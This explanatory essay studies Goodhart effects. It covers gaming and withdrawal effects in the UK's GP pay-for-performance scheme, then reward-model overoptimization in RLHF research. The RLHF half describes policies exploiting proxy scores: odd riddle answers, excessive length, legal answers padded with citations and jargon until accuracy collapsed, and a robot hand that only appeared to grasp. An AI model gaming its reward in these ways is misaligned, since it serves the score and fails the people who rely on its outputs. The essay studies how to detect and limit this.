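Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. They compared recorded care with the level predicted by the trend before payment. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above trend after one year, but only 0.7 points above after three. Complex tasks, such as foot or eye checks for diabetics, were further above trend, by 24.3 points after one year and 10.1 after three.

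Care had been improving before 2004, and many practices had little room to do better. The government had underestimated how good care already was, so it paid nearly £300 million more than planned in the first year. Still, practices in poor areas caught up with those in rich ones. By the third year, emergency hospital admissions for conditions covered by the scheme had fallen by 7.7% relative to comparable admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in similar countries.

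Some of the apparent gains were only better record-keeping. Recorded advice to stop smoking rose quickly, for instance, but prescriptions of drugs that help people stop barely changed. Under one indicator, a practice received full payment for keeping a register of obese patients, even if the register listed only one patient.

Researchers disagree about whether GPs nudged blood pressure readings to just below the target. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that readings that counted for payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year. The clearest case of gaming concerns depression. From 2006 practices had to give newly diagnosed patients a questionnaire about its severity, which many GPs thought useless. Some GPs began to record "low mood" instead of depression, which didn't trigger the requirement, though the shift was small. In interviews, GPs were more willing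 to game an indicator when they saw little value in the care it rewarded. This suggests that how much people game a measure depends partly on whether they think it is useful.

In 2013 negotiators lowered the maximum share of practice income linked to the indicators from 25% to 15%, because many people thought the higher share distorted care. Nobody planned a proper evaluation of that cap.

### Paying practices by patient survey

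In 2006–07, the government also began tying GPs' pay to what patients said in a new national survey about getting an appointment. In 222 practices in the east of England, the payments had little effect on patients' experience in the first year, according to *Limited impact on patient experience of access* (2011).

The payments later moved into QOF, where two indicators were together worth 58.5 points. One rewarded practices whose patients said they could see a GP within two working days, and the other those whose patients said they could book further ahead. About £68 million of GPs' pay depended on patients' answers, or perhaps £7,000 to £8,000 for an average practice.

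Roland and Guthrie attribute large random swings in payments based on patient surveys to too few responses and a badly designed payment formula. A practice could improve its service and still receive less money. Suppose 100 patients respond each year, and the true share who can get an appointment rises from 80% to 82%. Sampling error alone gives the practice about a 36% chance of a lower score in the second year. If payment rises evenly between scores of 70% and 90%, a score 5 points too low costs the practice a quarter of the money available.

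GPs were furious. Digital Health's *QoF income falls trigger survey row* (2009) reports that average QOF points fell in all four countries of the UK in 2008–09, and that the share of English practices with full marks dropped from 7.5% to 2%. Laurence Buckman, who led the BMA's GP committee, said patients were about as satisfied as before and accused the government of unfairly changing the criteria. Crandles, who managed an Edinburgh practice, made a similar complaint in *This muddled patient survey is holding practice cash to ransom* (2009). In the GP magazine *Pulse*, Iacobucci put the losses across the UK at tens of millions of pounds. The survey had cost more than £20 million in two years.

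Random error can't explain the national results, because it cancels out over so many patients. Stirling, also in *Pulse*, reported that the share of English patients who could see a GP within two working days fell from 84% in 2008–09 to 80% a year later, and the share who could book ahead fell from 76% to 71%. In the online labour market, by contrast, scores rose once they mattered. Patients probably had less reason to be kind, since they answered by post about whether they had got an appointment, and the doctor didn't learn who had said what. Both questions asked about facts, so they don't fit the complaint by the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, that the survey was "too much like asking patients whether they were grateful".

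The main problem with the indicators was noise, not gaming, so a better measure was available. Surveying four times as many patients would have halved the error, but at a much higher cost. The government instead dropped both indicators in 2011. England kept the survey without the payments, and Iacobucci reported that ministers planned to use it to hold the new national NHS board to account. Northern Ireland ended its own survey.

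### Twelve indicators lose their payments

In 2014 the NHS in England stopped paying for a large group of clinical indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of these indicators, and 6 that were still paid for, from 2010 to 2017, using electronic records from 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. For each indicator, it compared what practices recorded with a projection of the earlier trend.

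Recorded care fell on all 12 indicators in the first year after payment was removed. The drops ranged from 5.8 percentage points, for noting whether patients smoked, to 62.3 points, for lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. The 6 indicators that still carried payment hardly changed, so an overall decline in general practice is unlikely to explain the falls. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018) reports that all 12 were still well below trend after three years.

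In an earlier withdrawal in 2006, the NHS stopped paying practices for eight indicators, and a study found no decline in performance on them up to 2012. But practices could still earn money indirectly from seven of them. For example, the NHS no longer paid them to measure heart patients' blood pressure but still paid them to control it, which they couldn't demonstrate without measuring it.

### Scotland drops the scheme

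Scotland abolished QOF in April 2016 to cut paperwork and give GPs more time for patients. Groups of 10 to 15 practices would instead work together on improvements, with no central targets or payments for hitting them. Scottish officials continued to collect data on some of the old indicators for three years, while England kept its scheme.

Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 16 indicators in 979 Scottish and 7,921 English practices for three years before and three years after the abolition. After one year, 12 of the 16 had fallen significantly in Scotland relative to England, and 10 were still significantly lower after three years. The share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan dropped from 65% to 24%.

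The comparison with England is useful because anything that affected practices across Britain, such as a shortage of GPs, should show up in both countries. But a trend estimated from three yearly figures is uncertain, and the pandemic prevented a longer follow-up. The 16 indicators also leaned heavily towards heart disease and diabetes.

### Worse care or worse records?

A GP who stops recording advice may still be giving it, so judging how much care changed requires knowing how each piece of information enters the record. Laboratories send test results to the practice's computer automatically, and doctors issue almost all prescriptions electronically. Doctors and nurses have to enter care plans and advice by hand, in a form that the scheme counts. Blood pressure is an intermediate case because a GP can take a reading and type it into the free-text notes, where colleagues can see it but the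 indicator doesn't count it.

The table compares falls after three years. The English figures are relative to each indicator's earlier trend, and the Scottish figures are relative to both that trend and England.

| Indicator | How it enters the record | Payment ended | Change after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice, high blood pressure | By hand | England, 2014 | −71.6 |
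| Free of seizures, epilepsy | By hand | England, 2014 | −53.6 |
| Care plan, serious mental illness | By hand | Scotland, 2016 | −40.2 |
| Foot check, diabetes | By hand | Scotland, 2016 | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure on target, high blood pressure | By hand, as a coded reading | Scotland, 2016 | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar test, serious mental illness | Laboratory | England, 2014 | −37.5 |
| Cholesterol on target, heart disease | Laboratory | England, 2014 | −10.1 |
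| Thyroid test, underactive thyroid | Laboratory | England, 2014 | −9.2 |
| Blood sugar on target (loosest target), diabetes | Laboratory | Scotland, 2016 | −5.0 |
| Drugs to prevent clots, heart disease | Mostly prescriptions | Scotland, 2016 | −1.4 (could be chance) |

Information recorded by hand mostly fell much further, so much of the drop was probably in recording. This is especially clear for epilepsy, because half of all patients can't have started having seizures again when the payments stopped. But laboratory tests fell too, and a missing result usually means that nobody did the test. Morales and colleagues conclude that abolition probably had small negative effects on actual care in Scotland. Martin Roland, one of Minchin's co-authors, thinks the smaller falls in core clinical care were real, but that the larger falls in documented advice should be interpreted more cautiously.

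Even scores on the laboratory indicators can fall without any change in patients' health. Ho and colleagues point out that QOF counts a patient with no result as having missed the target. Suppose a practice tests 90 of its 100 heart patients and 80% of those tested have their cholesterol on target, giving a score of 72%. If it then tests only 77, and 80% of them are on target, the score drops to about 62% although nobody's cholesterol has changed. Missed tests could therefore account for the whole 10.1-point fall in England. Less testing is still worse care, because doctors can't adjust treatment for a problem they haven't found, but it is less alarming than a tenth of patients losing control of their cholesterol.

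Laboratory indicators fell less in Scotland than in England. One reason may be the choice of tests. Doctors treating diabetes need to know a patient's blood sugar whether or not anyone pays them to test it, while a yearly test for someone with serious mental illness is easier to forget. The way payment ended may also matter. English practices could still earn money on other indicators, so they had a reason to move staff time to those, a shift that Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks predicts. In Scotland all the payments stopped at once, so practices had no such reason to favour one task over another. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

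Commissioners in Tower Hamlets, in east London, let practices leave QOF without losing income and join a local scheme that encouraged more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found that 29 of the 36 practices left and that their QOF performance then fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Practices chose whether to leave, so those that did may have differed from the seven that stayed.

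### Do practices end up worse than before?

For 14 sets of indicators, Ho and colleagues had data on both the start and the end of payment. The median indicator was 1.4 points above its trend three years after payment began and 3.9 points below its trend three years after payment ended. If payment had only sped up care that doctors wanted to give anyway, ending it should at worst have undone the gain.

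The difference may overstate the damage, because practices already near the maximum in 2004 couldn't keep improving at their old rate. It may also show that payment had replaced some of GPs' own motivation, which did not return when payment ended. Alcohol screening in England fits this explanation. Payment from 2008 brought no detectable benefit, but when it stopped in 2015, screening quickly fell below its 2008 level.

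Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Bruce Guthrie co-wrote the review and all the studies above that measure withdrawal in Scotland. Roland advised the negotiators who designed QOF. Neither defends the scheme uncritically, and the data are mostly public, but a few analyses by people not involved in it would help.

### The case for ending it

Responding to the 2018 study in Pulse, Andrew Green of the BMA's GP committee said the decline was expected. He argued that the indicators capture what doctors write down, not what they do, and that eye screening and seizures would be as common as before. He is probably right about both examples, but the argument doesn't work for laboratory tests. For those, he said nobody had proved that patients need them every year. A diabetic whose cholesterol is well controlled may lose little by waiting longer. If so, part of the fall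 is GPs using their judgement, and the indicator was rewarding unnecessary tests.

The indicators covered a small part of a GP's work, and critics also complained that the rest suffered. These studies can't address that complaint, but there is some evidence for it. Three years after QOF began, indicators that had never carried payment were a median of 1.9 points below their trend, and patients found it harder to see their usual doctor. Ending the payments may have reversed some of this, and Morales and colleagues note that Scotland's new approach may have improved GPs' job satisfaction. However, Scottish officials kept data only on the old indicators, so researchers could see the harm from ending payments but not most of the possible benefits.

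In a *Pulse* survey in October 2017, almost half of GPs wanted QOF scrapped. Roland and Guthrie blame its unpopularity partly on paperwork at a time of rising workloads. They also say that later indicators offered smaller health gains for more work, or served managers' aims instead of clinical ones. They recommended keeping some data collection after any withdrawal. Morales and colleagues add that the data should be hard to distort, for example by counting prescriptions for blood pressure drugs as well as blood pressure readings.

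### What England still pays for

England still runs QOF as a voluntary scheme. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 437 points for clinical care and 145 for public health, 582 in total, down from 1,000 in 2008–09. According to Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m*, 18 of those points are new and worth about £25 million. At that rate, the whole scheme costs around £800 million a year.

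The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) reports that NHS England imposed this year's changes after the BMA's GP committee for England rejected the contract offer. Two new indicators reward referring obese patients to weight management programmes and making better use of medicines, which is more demanding than having one patient on a register. NHS England also added payments for improvement in childhood vaccinations, to reward practices that may not reach the usual thresholds.

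A new diabetes indicator requires a practice to complete all eight checks that national guidelines recommend. If a practice did each check for 95% of patients and the misses were independent, only 66% of patients would have all eight. The actual figure would be higher because the same patients tend to miss several checks. The rule gives practices much more reason to follow up a patient who lacks one check than a patient who lacks five. The indicator is harder to game than many of the old ones, though, because four of the eight checks are laboratory tests.

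## Better reward models against penalties in controlled experiments

Researchers who train language models can repeat a training run with a more accurate score or a tighter limit on how strongly they optimize the model for it. They can also design the experiment so that they know the true value of every answer. In British general practice, nobody could rerun the system with a different payment formula or look up how good the care behind each record was.

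### How a model learns from people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and use these to train a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

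The usual reward model assumes that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, people should pick it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. The training algorithm maximizes

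expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3. If β is 0.1, that answer loses 0.23 points of reward, so making it more likely helps only if its score makes up for the loss. Doubling β has the same effect on the policy's choices as halving the weight on the reward model's score, so the penalty resembles the weight cap on the call centre's rating.

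Best-of-n needs no further training, since the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Its KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred.

A developer can therefore improve the measure by using a larger reward model or training it on more comparisons, or reduce optimization pressure by raising β, choosing a smaller n or ending training early.

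### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how well each of these choices serves people's true preferences would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and came from an earlier OpenAI project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

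The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Training past the peak is overoptimization. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" got the highest proxy score. Among 100, a description of a tornado did, with a proxy score almost four times as high as the sponge's but a far lower gold score. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

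Gao and colleagues fitted those curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance from the reference policy. They scaled the gold score so that the initial policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The formulas are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (A − B × ln d),

where A describes how much optimization helps and B how quickly the benefit wears off. (They call these coefficients α and β, but their β is not the penalty.) They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well. That is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

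The paper plots the coefficients without listing them, so the values in this table are illustrative. The better reward model's B is 20% lower.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score, A = 0.8, B = 0.16 | Gold score, A = 0.8, B = 0.128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 47,000 | 3.12 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 1.22 |

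The score peaks at d = A/2B, where its height is A²/4B. A caption in the paper gives A/2B as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The best number of answers to pick from is about 1,400 with the weaker reward model and about 47,000 with the better one. With the weaker model, picking from only 100 answers gives a score just 6% below the peak. The better model adds 0.05 to the score at n = 10 and 0.31 at n = 47,000, so, as in the call-centre example, a more accurate measure helps more when optimization is stronger.

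With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), where it equals B × d. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.2, the peak is 1.48, at d = 7.4. Cutting B by a tenth raises the peak to 1.86 and moves it to d = 10.3. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar score, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

In the earlier example of applicants and test scores, the winner's true value never fell as the number of applicants grew. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and conclude that something other than such noise must cause the decline in gold reward. They mainly suspect that the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data,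 the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and B fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially, so the developer has to pay for new judgements.

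Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The formulas for the effect of data were less tidy than those for size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with a theory and a larger experiment. They treat optimization as choosing among possible answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A KL limit of K lets a policy pick roughly the best of e^K answers. Since the best of N draws averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, the policy can gain at most σ√(2K).

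The data set a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those is relevant to any one prompt. The gain therefore can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose p × M is 100. The second term in the brackets is then 5.3, so raising the KL limit above 5.3 leaves the ceiling at 3.3 standard deviations. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the useful limit rises to 9.9 and the ceiling to 4.5. The extra data raise the ceiling by 37%, but only if the developer also raises the KL limit. The formula does not predict how fast the score falls if she raises it too far.

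Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the height of the gold peak closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). A line in ln M fitted about as well (0.990), so the experiment can't settle the exact formula for that proxy, but a line in M fitted much worse (0.571). Under either of the better formulas, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak by about as much as the previous one, or slightly less, so improving the proxy through data alone requires many times more comparisons for each further gain.

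Developers can also train a new reward model partway through a run, on fresh comparisons of the answers the policy now gives. If a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gold score of B × d × ln k. In the example above, using two stages instead of one would add about 1.0 to the peak of 1.48. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the stages don't get too short.

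### A penalty that works like stopping early

Gao and colleagues also repeated their reinforcement learning runs with different KL penalties. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same whatever the penalty. Raising β therefore gives the same result as using no penalty and ending the run sooner. In the example with a peak of 1.48, a policy that stops at a distance of 5 scores 1.39, whether it stops because of a penalty or because the developer ends the run. No penalty could have raised its score to the 1.86 that the better reward model made possible.

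At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other runs.

Lambert argues that optimizing a reward model requires regularization, meaning restraints such as the KL penalty, because the reward is at best a proxy. The early-stopping result is compatible with this, since a penalty that halts the policy near the peak does prevent the decline. Gao and colleagues' experiment is evidence against only the stronger claim that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at the same distance from the initial policy.

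The stronger claim could still hold elsewhere. They warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far the policy can move in each update even when the KL penalty is zero. That limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why. So the equivalence with early stopping covers only one kind of restraint in one setting.

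To use either a penalty or early stopping well, the developer also has to find where the gold score peaks, but in practice she can't see a gold score. Lambert describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Those evaluations are the check measure. Without one, a developer may set β too high and lose some of the improvement the reward model could provide, or set it too low and train past the peak without noticing.

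### Several reward models at once

A larger reward model usually requires a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive to train. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper improvement in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five copies of the same reward model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the part that outputs the score. The copies give similar scores to familiar answers and tend to give different scores to unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread in scores is a sign that they may be wrong.

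They tested three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last column of this invented example shows the mean minus half the variance.

| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Y | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

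One faulty reward model is enough to make X win on the mean, while the two cautious rules choose Y.

The set-up was close to that of Gao and colleagues, with openly available models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues added a version with 25% of the labels reversed at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization under either cautious rule up to n = 12,500. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing the mean did lead to overoptimization when labels were noisy.

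Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with a much lower score. This is good evidence that the remedies work better together, as the call-centre model predicts. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

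"No overoptimization" here means none within the tested range, and the peak might only have moved further out. The bigger worry is that the five copies share their mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of badly overrating some odd kind of answer. If the errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases, and using the lowest score gives good protection. If the error comes from the data, all five make it together, and the chance is still 10%. Shared errors are likely because the copies start from the same model and train on the same comparisons, and changing the seed can't correct an error learned from the labels. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reached a similar conclusion.

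### Accurate judges that make poor trainers

Some newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such models as judges to train policies that write short stories. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from pairs of Reddit stories, where the higher-voted story counted as better. It then labelled story pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and the update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

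Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Accuracy was also misleading when comparing versions of the same reasoning judge. The version from 250 training steps agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time, yet it trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

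The two kinds of judge also learned by different algorithms, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. It does show that a developer choosing between remedies can't tell how much she has improved a measure by testing it on old data. The marketplace's 90-day trial of verbal rating scales had the same weakness, because it ended before anyone had a reason to inflate the ratings. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well. Both findings may be right, since Gao and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in size and amount of data.

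In the story-writing experiment, a larger judge did help, even when it was larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a verdict-only judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the policy's five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 163 points means the gold judge would choose the better policy's stories about 72% of the time.

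Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of regularization. The peak gold rating was 1,122 at the weakest setting (0.002) and 357 at the strongest (0.1). The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the policies may not have reached their peaks, and a weaker penalty let them optimize further. The result doesn't conflict with the early-stopping view, but it shows how much a penalty can lower the gold rating when the judge is good enough to support more optimization.

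### Checkable answers and rubrics

Some tasks don't need a model of people's preferences, because a program can check whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert calls training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He describes it as the newest type of post-training and says it improves performance in areas where answers can be checked. Lambert's slide in *Lecture 10* adds that this training also uses regularization, but with different best practices. A checkable reward removes most of the error that a reward model adds, but it misses whatever the check doesn't cover, such as whether the code is readable.

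A rubric lies between the two. It lists criteria for one prompt, such as "names the deadline for appeal", and another model judges whether an answer meets them. This narrows what the judge has to decide, much as Oregon's survey replaced a general question about teaching with ten specific ones. But a policy can learn to meet each criterion only superficially. The experiments with gold reward models above also did not use rubrics, so their curves may not apply here.

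Badly chosen reward criteria can do a lot of harm. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and scored it only on its number of case citations, its use of legal jargon and the length of its answers. They recorded correctness but did not reward it. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy.

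Much of this may be a side effect of a length limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had to put the answer last, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. Responses grew until they reached it, and the answer may just have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer, and they ran the training only once. In either case, the score rewarded something that damaged the true value.

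The KL penalty did not help. By step 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set had fallen to 33%, from 50% at step 15, although the recorded KL divergence was only about 0.007. A KL limit tight enough to prevent this drop would have prevented almost any training. In the call-centre model, the best weight for such a score is zero.

Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding correct answers, penalizing missing ones, asking for the answer first, and counting only citations that exist in a case database. Rewarding correct answers may do little by itself. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so a model that is right 55.6% of the time when it answers, as theirs was before training, would earn only 0.11 on average for answering. Penalizing missing answers is probably more useful, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

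### How well does a gold reward model stand in for people?

The evidence for larger reward models, more data and ensembles comes almost entirely from experiments in which a model plays the part of people.

| Experiment | Parameters of the gold model | Parameters of the proxies | Training comparisons | Labels reversed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | Up to 90,000 | None |
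| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Up to 46,000 | None or 25% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | Up to 300,000 | None or 33.6% |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32 billion | 0.6 to 14 billion | About 21,800 | None |

These experiments show convincingly that a policy can exploit the difference between a small scorer and a larger one. That difference is probably easier to close than the one between a reward model and people, because a gold model applies the same rule every time and its errors may resemble the proxy's. Gao and colleagues built both reward models from the same family and worried that the similarity could make their results misleading. The gold score also rises and then falls when the families differ, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, so a shared family doesn't explain the pattern. But the gold score may well peak at a longer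 distance than people's satisfaction would.

Reversing labels at random simulates annotators' random errors, but not their biases. When errors are random, the better answer still wins most comparisons, so more data will reveal it. But if annotators lean towards longer or more flattering answers, more data only teaches the reward model that preference more precisely. The experiments can't detect this problem because they treat the gold score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

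Gold models also have flaws. In the riddle example, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than "A sponge". The gold judge of stories agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and votes are themselves a rough guide to quality. Raychev and colleagues examined the stories behind one of the high ratings and found that 94% opened with the same line.

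Raychev and colleagues also had a different and much larger judge compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of small judge. It chose the verdict-only side 42 times, whereas the gold ratings of those policies imply about 60 on the usual Elo scale. The check was small, used another automated judge, and followed different instructions, and they call it inconclusive. It does suggest that part of the advantage they measured came from the gold judge's particular preferences.

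A more direct test would have people compare answers from before, at and after the gold peak, without knowing which was which. If their preferences peaked at the same distance, the curves could guide when to stop training. Aouad and colleagues leave experiments with human preferences to future work, along with experiments that fully train the policy instead of selecting among its answers.

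## What keeping a model close to its reference can and cannot prevent

In the experiments with gold reward models, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. A short derivation shows which answers the policy favours once training converges, and why a bad answer can dominate even with the penalty.

### The policy that the penalty produces

Let Q be an answer's probability under the reference policy and P its probability after training. If training has found the best policy for the penalized objective, moving a sliver of probability from answer A to answer B gains nothing. Per unit of probability, the move changes the expected reward by r_B − r_A and the penalty by β × [ln(P_B/Q_B) − ln(P_A/Q_A)]. These must be equal for every pair of answers, which is only possible if

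P = Q × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one answer scores x points more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(x/β).

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. The reward model scores a plain correct answer 1 and an excellent one 2, which are also their true values. It scores a confident but nonsensical answer 6, though that answer's true value is 0.

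| | Plain | Excellent | Nonsense | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.57 | 1.51 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 32.7% | 59.2% | 8.1% | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 86.1% | 5.42 | 0.25 | 5.60 |

The penalty limits how far the probabilities move. With β = 1, the odds of nonsense against the plain answer rise 148-fold. But halving β squares that factor, to about 22,000, which is enough to make an answer that the reference policy gave once in a thousand tries the most likely one.

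Adjusting the penalty can raise the true value to at most about 1.54, near β = 1.25. If a better reward model scored the nonsense 3 instead of 6, a penalty of 0.5 would give a true value of 1.80.

### When rare errors are very large

A real model can write a vast number of answers, so the outcome depends on how common large scoring errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly than any exponential.

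Suppose the score is the true value V plus an independent error X. The factor e^((V+X)/β) then splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so training shifts the true value exactly as it would if the score had no error. If V and X are both normal with variance 1 and β is 0.5, the average true value rises by 2 and so does the average error. The KL divergence is 4, compared with 2 for the same gain from a perfect score. The error wastes distance but does no harm, and a smaller β always brings more true value. This is the good case in Kwa and colleagues' theory. (Strictly, the tails have to be lighter than exponential. With an exactly exponential tail, the penalized objective has no maximum once β falls below some threshold.)

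When the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, another policy can get a much higher average score while staying close to the reference. It behaves like the reference nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose the reference policy's answer scores above t with probability 1/t³. The trained policy raises that probability to 10/t and keeps the relative probabilities unchanged among answers above t and among answers below t.

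| Threshold t | Reference policy's chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | About 15 | 0.02 |

As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the average score stays about 15 points higher. If the high scores come from error, the true value hardly changes, because the policy changes so few of its answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The same method fails with normally distributed errors, because extreme answers become rare so fast that the KL divergence needed to keep the 15-point gain grows with t.

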